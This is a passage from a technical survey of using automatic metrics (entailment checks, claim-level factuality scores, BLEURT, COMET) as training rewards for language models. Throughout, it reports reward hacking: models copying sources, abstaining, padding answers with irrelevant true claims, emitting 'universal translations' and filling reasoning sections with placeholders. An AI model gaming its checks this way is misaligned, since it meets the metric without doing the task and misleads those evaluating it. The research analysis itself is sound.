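Roit and colleagues also compared their method with preference learning. They trained a model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, and compared it with published summaries from the system that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human comparisons:

| Training | Classifier: entailed (%) | Question-based check | Length in tokens |
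|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1 | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 26.6 |
| Human preferences | 94.6 | 74.2 | 37.1 |

The entailment-trained model scored higher on both checks, but this is weak evidence that its summaries were better. The first column is the reward it was trained on, and the classifier already accepted 94.1% of summaries before reinforcement learning. The question-based check is more independent and showed an advantage of about 3 points, which shrank to 0.7 when the researchers applied the same models to news articles.

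The entailment-trained model was also larger, with 11 billion parameters to the other model's 6 billion. The summaries from preference training were about 40% longer, so they had more opportunities for mistakes but probably also contained more information. Most importantly, nobody asked people which summaries they preferred, so the results show only that training on entailment raises entailment scores more than preference training does.

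In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) came closer to answering this. They generated two similar summaries of each article and scored both with the method from *SummaC* and with a measure of similarity to the source. If both scores favoured the same summary, they used the pair as a training example. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred summary more likely and the other less likely without a separate reward model.

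This approach uses only the order of the scores, so the classifier's exact probabilities matter less. Ye and colleagues chose it partly because using the scores directly as rewards had often made their models lose earlier abilities, unless both the summariser and the scoring model were large. This is consistent with the collapse of the smallest model in the RLEF experiments.

They evaluated the results with AlignScore, a consistency checker they had not used for training. On XSum, the score rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a version of Llama 3.2. On TL;DR, the models trained on human preferences scored 1.2 to 11.8 points lower than the supervised ones.

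GPT-4o mini, judging overall quality, nevertheless favoured the models trained on human preferences. Summaries from the models trained for consistency won only 39% to 43% of these comparisons, and they lost to ordinary supervised summaries in seven of eight tests. When Ye and colleagues asked the judge for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail, while those from their own models tended to leave out details that might be wrong.

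A language model is an imperfect substitute for human readers, and Ye and colleagues note that this one had learned from human preferences. Still, the result suggests that consistency and appeal can conflict, which the questions in the RLEF evaluation were not designed to detect.

### Copying in answers based on sources

Entailment checks are now also used as rewards for systems that retrieve passages and write longer answers from them. Here, a model can satisfy the check by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker judged the passages to support:

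| Training | Reward (%) | Words copied (%) | Words per answer | Questions declined (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward minus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Exact match measures agreement with the known correct answers. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers became much worse. The KL penalty prevented more copying, but the model declined more questions and wrote shorter answers. A direct penalty for copying led it to decline almost two-thirds of the questions.

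In a separate dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker's preference for copied text was not simply a mistake. At these rates, an answer entirely in the model's own words would receive an average reward of 0.878, and one made up of copied sentences 0.981. The reward correctly favors copying as safer, but it doesn't measure whether the model can explain the material accurately in its own words.

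GRPO made this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Of the sentences whose probability it changed, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones in the model's own words, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Pham and colleagues changed the reward to credit individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, fewer than half of its words are copied in runs of five or more, and the question alone doesn't support it. The last condition excludes empty statements such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences the model wrote for the same question.

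They tested this on four models and five datasets. In the median case, the error rate for sentences in the model's own words fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences of this kind rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one Llama model, finding 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. In 75 comparisons, the annotators preferred the new answers 22 times and the original ones 12 times, and the rest were ties.

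The new reward has gaps too. It counts close paraphrases as the model's own writing, although the trained models usually produced fewer of them than before. It also gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models declined less often when the passages did not contain the answer.

Systems that search for their own evidence can also game the check by changing how much they retrieve. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that gets a reward for a correct answer only if an NLI check finds its claims sufficiently supported. The paper warns that such a system could retrieve too little, leaving fewer claims to support, or so much that almost any claim has support. To address this, the paper adds a separate reward for relevant searches.

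Other researchers apply similar checks to a model's reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a classifier to check individual sentences of the reasoning. To detect reward hacking, it also measures how similar each sentence is to the preceding text, since a model could otherwise collect rewards by repeating what it had already established.

*GRACE* (2026) gives a reason to accept this extra complexity. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for its task results, its answers improved, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps, as scored by one judge model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps reversed the fall and improved the answers further.

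## Rewards that check the separate claims of a long answer

A single verdict on a whole text becomes less informative as the text gets longer. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being right. A yes-or-no check would fail most such answers, and would give an answer with one wrong date the same mark as one with 15 invented claims. Many long answers also have no source document to serve as the premise of an entailment check. Researchers have therefore computed rewards by splitting an answer into claims, looking for evidence on each, judging them separately and combining the verdicts.

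### Questions as a check on summaries

Some earlier rewards for summaries used questions instead of claims. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) rewarded a model partly for how well its summary could be used to answer questions. The rest of the reward covered fluency, length and word overlap with the reference. These questions measure coverage, because a summary that leaves out the answer loses reward.

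*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a metric that checks a summary's accuracy by generating questions about its names and noun phrases. A question-answering model answers each question once from the summary and once from the article, and the score depends on how many words the two answers share.

QAGS was too slow for training. Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, estimated that scoring six summaries for each of 287,112 news articles would take 584 days on one graphics processor. Their replacement, QUALS, uses a single model that writes question–answer pairs from the summary. It then compares how readily the same model would have written each pair from the document:

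QUALS = average over pairs of [log p(pair | document) − log p(pair | summary)]

Here log p is the average log probability per token. In one example, a summary gave an AirAsia flight the number of a Germanwings flight, 4U 9525. The pair about the flight number scored −2.615, while the correct pair about the airline scored −0.054.

QUALS was about 55 times faster, but it failed as a direct reward. After a few hundred REINFORCE updates, the summaries became unintelligible and the scoring model could no longer generate meaningful questions about them. Nan and colleagues instead used QUALS to select training examples. They trained the summarizer to make high-scoring reference summaries more likely and its own low-scoring summaries of the same articles less likely.

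This worked better. Annotators compared the new summaries with ordinary ones for 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They found the new summaries more accurate in 18 cases and less accurate in 7, and more informative in 42 cases and less informative in 22. QUALS does not reward covering more of the article, so the reference summaries in the training data probably helped to preserve content.

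### Claim precision and F1@K

FActScore, which dates from 2023, checks claims directly. A language model first rewrites the text as atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris" becomes one claim about the year, which is wrong, and one about the city, which is right. A second model decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim. With S supported claims out of a total of T, the score is the claim precision:

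P = S / T

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts this method to more varied text. It extracts only verifiable claims, ignoring opinions, advice and fiction. It enters each claim into Google Search, and a language model judges the claim against up to ten results.

VeriScore also measures recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer should contain, so the method sets a target, K, for each type of question. K is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested:

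R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose K is 20 and three models answer the same question:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Long, with a few errors | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Very long, half unsupported | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A precision reward tends to favour short answers, because an extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current precision. A model with three safe claims therefore cannot raise its expected score by adding a fourth, and may lower it. The same incentive led summarisers trained on entailment to drop details.

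F1@K has the opposite bias. When S is no more than K, it simplifies to 2S / (K + T), which has the same form as ROUGE-L. The same rule therefore applies, and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer, a guess with a 14% chance of being supported meets that threshold. The very long answer scores more than twice as high as the short one, despite having 25 unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours long outputs and that longer answers aren't always better.

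### Preference pairs from factuality scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to produce data for a preference method. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored them all, and compared every pair for the same person. They labeled the biography with the higher precision as preferred, so people didn't have to read or compare the biographies.

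They trained on these pairs with DPO, which lowers the following loss:

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the preferred text, y₂ is the other one, ρ is the frozen starting model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the other. As in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, only the order of the scores matters, so a pair with precisions of 90% and 89% counts as much as one with 90% and 30%.

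These are the average numbers of facts per answer for versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters:

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat version, with human preferences | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| FActScore pairs | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
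| Confidence pairs | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

The pairs rewarded only precision, but the model trained on FActScore pairs also stated more correct facts than the supervised model. All the candidate answers were short paragraphs, so the model may have had little to gain from saying less.

Tian and colleagues built the confidence pairs without outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. Training on these pairs also reduced errors but didn't increase the number of correct facts.

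Human checks supported the main result. For biographies from Llama 1, raters put accuracy at 58.2% before training on FActScore pairs and 84.6% afterwards, while FActScore rose from 66.9% to 92.1%. The automatic score was about eight points too high both times, but it measured the improvement fairly well.

Training also changed the style. GPT-4 rated the new Llama 1 answers as less conversational for 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. FActScore doesn't measure conversational tone or the order of facts.

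*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead starts from ordinary preference pairs and uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct the pairs where preference and factuality conflict.

### Claim checks during training

Preference pairs collected in advance show the mistakes of the starting model, and they become less relevant as training changes it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead ran VeriScore on new answers throughout training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, then trained it with a variant of GRPO on this reward:

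reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

The first term is a version of precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep the answer relevant. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the starting model's answers that GPT-4o decided in favour of the new ones:

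| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
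| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a precision reward leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but in this table it increased the number of supported claims. The 1 in the denominator, added to avoid division by zero, helps explain this because it slightly rewards detail. In the example with three answers, the short one would earn 3/4, or 0.75, and the long one with a few errors would earn 20/26, or 0.77.

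The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The detail term made this worse, producing the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model with the relevance term and without the detail term.

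A model trained with DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Part of the difference in win rate comes from the relevance term, since online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that subtracting the share of false claims from the task reward encourages reward hacking in long answers. Its reward weights the claims to limit the effect of redundant ones, and adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the answer performs its medical task. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an automated check against a list of facts with a length penalty and a reward model learned from preferences.

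### A single verdict based on retrieved evidence

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, returned to scoring the answer as a whole. A program retrieves passages related to the answer, and a language model checks whether they contradict it. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

They compared this binary reward with VeriScore on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to judge answers to general instructions:

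| Training | Long answers: incorrect claims (%) | Short questions: wrong answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The binary and VeriScore rewards reduced errors in long answers by similar amounts, but the VeriScore reward made general answers much worse. One likely reason is that adding irrelevant facts can raise the VeriScore reward, which is based on the percentage of supported claims, but can't change the binary reward from 0 to 1. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

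One weakness of the comparison is that Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helped to protect those scores. It is unclear how they applied this rule to the VeriScore model, whose AlpacaEval score fell by 23%.

The binary reward also has a loophole, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly earns 0.7 on average if it answers and 1 if it abstains. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from always abstaining. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty solved the problem.

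With a suitable penalty, the model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. It was right on 40.2% of the questions it did answer, up from 22.3%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

A method called KnowRL scores abstaining differently, giving 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On these points alone, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that the released KnowRL model declined most questions in SimpleQA, another factual test. The model's published score leaves out refusals, which makes it look more accurate than it would if all questions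 were counted.

### Missing evidence and wrong verdicts

Search results often don't settle whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 GPT-4 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The search results didn't mention the two together, and a longer search by Song and colleagues found no evidence either way.

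VeriScore counts obscure true claims as unsupported, so they lower a model's score as much as false ones do. The claims it marked as supported tended to resemble encyclopedia sentences. This may push models towards safe generalities, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model wrote more superficial text.

A reward that penalises only contradictions can let an invented detail pass if the retrieved pages don't mention the subject. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried using the percentage of claims that weren't contradicted as the reward, and the model produced correct but less relevant statements.

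The checking model also makes mistakes. The fine-tuned verifier in VeriScore reached an F1 of 0.84 against the annotators' verdicts. If a checking model's mistakes consistently favour certain kinds of claims, the model trained on its scores will learn to write more claims of those kinds.

### The cost of checking

In the FActScore research, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check each biography, at a cost of about $4. Automatic checking is cheaper, but training requires far more checks. Using VeriScore with commercial models to check 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each.

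Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. The original version of VeriScore took two minutes per answer, so checking all 16,000 one at a time would have taken 22 days. They cut the time to less than five seconds per answer by running the steps in parallel. The claim checks alone required 32 graphics processors, as many as they used to update the model. Each answer also needed around 40 web searches, one for each claim.

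The binary reward avoids much of this work because the checker reads the whole answer at once. Chen, Asai and colleagues also collected web pages for every prompt before training. Their system processed two to four times as many answers in the same time as one based on VeriScore. But they found the pages by searching for a known response to each prompt, so the pages may contain nothing about other claims the model later makes.

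*EAVer* (Yu, 2026) keeps the separate claims but groups related ones. Its checker searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds for other claims in the same answer.

### Independent comparisons

Later tests found smaller benefits. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward and measured the average F1@K on five sets of questions:

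| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 24.2 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama, but neither did much for the two smaller Qwen models, which Chen, Asai and colleagues had used. The choice of measure doesn't easily explain the conflict between the two groups' results. If a model keeps its correct claims and drops most of its false ones, F1@K should rise too, yet the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's F1@K on biographies only from 39.9 to 40.1. The groups' different training prompts may have contributed.

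Luo and colleagues got better results by using VeriScore to label training examples. They scored each step of a model's reasoning, marked it as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 remove from the answer anything based on unreliable steps. Supervised training on these examples raised F1@K by 2.6 to 10.3 points. As with QUALS, the score was more useful for preparing examples than as a direct reward.

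Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same Llama model with each method and ran four common tests, the only significant improvements over the original model were two results on long answers.

Their run with the VeriScore reward used only a tenth of the published training, so it can't show what the full method would achieve. On one set of general questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, while the number of supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. In 36% of this model's biographies, they found claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the question.

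The evaluation had the same problem. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the source of evidence, the value of K or the judging model affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

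## Learned metrics and combined scores as rewards

Claim checks are slow and cover only accuracy, while learned metrics use a neural network to score a text's overall quality in a single pass. Researchers built the best-known ones to evaluate translations and later used them as rewards. Several capture meaning much better than BLEU, but training on them has produced some strange cases of reward hacking.

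### How BERTScore matches words

*BERTScore* compares an output with a reference, as BLEU does, but the words don't have to be identical. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

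precision = average over output tokens of the highest similarity to any reference token

recall = average over reference tokens of the highest similarity to any output token

The final score combines precision and recall with the same formula as F1@K. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence.

For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which is a much better paraphrase. With invented similarities of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 for the four pairs of words, the paraphrase would get a BERTScore of 0.88.

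Negation remains difficult for BERTScore. In the stroke example, every word of the false output A also occurs in the reference. BERTScore can penalise A only because the reference's "not" has no good match in A and because omitting it slightly changes the vectors of the other words.

### Training BLEURT and COMET on human ratings

BERTScore uses no human ratings, whereas *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained BERT to predict them. The model takes an output and its reference and returns a single score, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and a human rating.

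Sellam and colleagues had few ratings to train on, only 5,360 for one test, so they added a preparatory training stage. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words, dropping words, or translating the text into another language and back, which produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered passages. They trained the model to predict several automatic scores for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the output of an entailment classifier.

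On translations into English from the 2017 WMT competition, Kendall's τ with human ratings was 0.324 for BLEU, 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.625 for BLEURT. BLEURT reached 0.598 without the preparatory stage. Most of the improvement over BLEU therefore came from using a pretrained language model, and the human ratings added less.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, gave their metric the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. Two versions predict a score, either the amount of editing a translation needed or a count of its errors weighted by severity. A third version learns from pairs of translations of the same sentence, y₊ and y₋, where people rated y₊ higher:

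loss = max(0, d(source, y₊) − d(source, y₋) + ε) + max(0, d(reference, y₊) − d(reference, y₋) + ε)

Here d is the distance between the vectors for two sentences. The loss is zero when the better translation is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference by at least ε. This version did best on seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. For English–German, its τ was 0.427, compared with 0.248 for BLEU, so it agreed with people on about 71% of pairs of translations, while BLEU agreed on about 62%.

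This version of COMET is very close to a preference reward model, which also learns from better and worse outputs for the same input. It differs mainly in covering only translation and needing a reference. A later metric, COMETKiwi, uses only the source and the translation. *RIVAL* (2025) describes another metric, ReMedy, whose developers explicitly treated translation evaluation as reward modelling and trained on pairwise preferences because absolute ratings are noisy.

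### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested the effect of training translation systems on such metrics. They first trained the systems on next-word prediction, then continued with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time as the reward.

With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German system began translating unrelated sentences as the same garbled hotel review. Two versions of this review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against almost any reference.

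They found the same problem in BARTScore, which rates a text by how probable another language model finds it. A German–English system trained on BARTScore produced long strings of "Mallorca!" This table shows how four scores changed for English–German, in per cent, when each metric used as the reward had reached its peak:

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
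| BARTScore | −100.0 | −176.8 | −79.8 | −574.4 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | +15.0 | −435.0 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | +1.7 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, without the source | −31.7 | −11.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 |

A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. Training on COMET or on UniTE, a similar learned metric, lowered BLEU but did not cause a collapse. COMET's access to the source sentence can't fully explain this, because the version of UniTE in the table did not use the source.

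A developer who watched only BLEURT would have seen a 15% improvement and chosen the ruined model as the best. The collapse depended on the target language. Training on BLEURT left the other metrics fairly stable when the systems translated into English.

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews. The system could already write such sentences easily, and BLEURT failed to penalise them. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data had the same bias. BARTScore's weakness probably comes from measuring quality by probability, since simple repeated words are easy to predict.

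Combining metrics prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the translations by their entropy, which was 6.58 for the system trained on BLEURT alone, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. Training on BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET raised entropy to 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences and the same as for the human references. The hotel review shares little with most references, so a metric that compares individual words gives it a low score.

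Mixing the BLEURT reward with next-word training also worked. But Yan and colleagues judged these fixes by other automatic metrics, and they acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault that all the metrics share.

### Translation models trained on BLEU, COMET or both

Recent work applies the same rewards to large language models. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. The model had to reason first and then translate, with each part inside its own tags. An answer in the wrong format earned −3, and one in the right format earned 1 plus its BLEU score, its COMETKiwi score or the sum of both. These are the English–Chinese results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

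| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU by 8 points. Training on the sum achieved the full BLEU gain and about 70% of the COMETKiwi gain. For Chinese–English, training on BLEU alone lowered both learned metrics below their starting values.

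Training with the reward also worked better than supervised training, which raised the COMETKiwi score to 67.25. The required reasoning made little difference, since a model trained to translate directly reached 69.62. Some Llama models and models built for translation earned the format reward by filling the reasoning section with placeholder text.

Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty, yet their models did not collapse into a universal translation, perhaps because training made only one pass through a small dataset. Learned metrics can still be exploited. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives many examples of bad translations that score well on another metric, MetricX, and reports that these lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

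When reference translations are scarce, developers can combine two metrics that don't need them. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) gives equal weight to COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures whether sentences in different languages have similar meanings. LaBSE is meant to catch fluent translations that don't match the source. Across 5,060 translations, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.528, so each adds information the other lacks.

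How well a learned metric works also depends on the kind of text. *DeepTrans* (2025) objects to using COMET as a training goal partly because earlier research found the metric ineffective at evaluating literary translations.

### When one metric both trains and judges

The MT-R1-Zero results are hard to interpret because COMETKiwi served as both a reward and a test. XCOMET is a separate metric, but it belongs to the same family. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference and measure it in two other uses of metrics, selecting training data and choosing among finished translations.

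For the second use, a model wrote 20 translations of each sentence, and a metric selected the one most similar to the rest. The table shows the English–Chinese results:

| Translation chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy output) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting by COMET or BLEURT raised the score on that metric, but lowered the score on the other slightly and BLEU a lot. According to earlier research, people would normally prefer a system with a COMET gain this large more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here, because selecting by COMET also distorted the relationship between COMET scores and human ratings.

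Testing with a different metric may not solve the problem. In the other language pairs, selection by BLEURT raised COMET scores and vice versa. This could reflect better translations, but the two metrics have similar designs and training data, so they may also share mistakes. Using metrics to select training data had milder effects. Systems scored highest on the metric used to select their data, but on most metrics they also scored higher than systems trained on random data.

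Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they expect interference to be weaker when a metric affects only a model's training. The hotel reviews show that it can still be extreme.

Their remedy, MINTADJUST, learns to predict one metric from several others, using translations by systems that were not tuned on it. It then replaces the tuned system's inflated scores with these predictions. For most language pairs, it ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics, and it needed no new human ratings.

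Manakul and Gales (2020), in *CUED_SPEECH at TREC 2020 Podcast Summarisation Track*, compared two rewards for training a podcast summariser: ROUGE-L and a grader trained on 900 human-graded summaries. They judged the results by ROUGE, saw no clear advantage for the grader and used the ROUGE reward in their competition entry. They suspected that the grader's summaries might be better, but had no human ratings of those summaries to check this.

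### Three rewards for answer summaries

When no single score covers everything that matters, developers can add several:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

How much each score matters depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight in w. Suppose a group of translations has BLEU scores from 0.2 to 0.6 and COMETKiwi scores from 0.68 to 0.74. With equal weights, differences in BLEU will largely determine which translation gets the highest reward, because BLEU varies more. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying a single reward by a constant has no effect, but multiplying one score in a sum changes how much that score matters.

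Fabbri and colleagues combined three rewards in the forum-answer summariser described earlier:

- ROUGE-L encourages the summary to include the important content of the reference.
- Entailment encourages it to stay faithful to the answers.
- Semantic area encourages it to cover different points of view.

To compute the semantic area, a network turns each summary sentence into a vector, and a standard method reduces the vectors to points on a plane. The score is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains the points. Sentences about different things lie further apart and enclose a larger area. A summary of one or two sentences has zero area. An irrelevant sentence could increase the area, so this reward would be risky without the entailment check. Fabbri and colleagues rescaled the area to between 0 and 1, the range of the other two rewards.

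They used one of the three rewards for each small batch of training examples and switched to another for the next batch, rather than combining the rewards in a weighted sum. Over many batches, this should have roughly the same effect as equal weights. They did use explicit weights, 0.9 and 0.1, to balance reinforcement learning against next-word training. They started from ratios in earlier work and tuned the settings on a validation set.

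| Reward | ROUGE-L | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.41 | 48.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.46 | 49.29 |
| Entailment | 29.23 | 56.68 |
| Semantic area | 29.60 | 51.14 |
| All three | 29.65 | 51.18 |

Combining the rewards kept only about a third of the entailment gain. Human ratings of faithfulness still rose significantly, but ratings for covering several perspectives rose from 4.45 to 4.57 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

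The later *AnswerSumm* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the ROUGE reward and trained on summaries written by professional linguists. Reinforcement learning now barely changed the entailment score, which went from 0.77 to 0.76. The linguists' summaries scored 0.46 on entailment and 0.03 on semantic area, compared with 0.76 and 0.05 for the trained model. The model mostly copied sentences from the answers, and 4% of the words in its summaries did not appear there, compared with about 21% for the linguists. Changing the weights on the two rewards would not have corrected this, because both scored the model's summaries higher.

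### Weights fitted to human preferences

Developers can also estimate the weights from people's choices. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) did this in *REMOR* for a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. Their reward had nine parts. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of things such as criticism, examples or suggestions, and the ninth measured relevance using the METEOR score between the review and the paper.

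They had data from an earlier study in which people compared pairs of reviews. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse such choices, estimates the probability that people prefer review A to review B:

P(A preferred) = σ(w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + w₉[f₉(A) − f₉(B)])

Here f₁ to f₉ are the nine scores. The fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict the actual choices. Some weights were negative at first, which Taechoyotin and Acuna considered implausible, so they required all weights to be positive. They also adapted the model to allow for ties.

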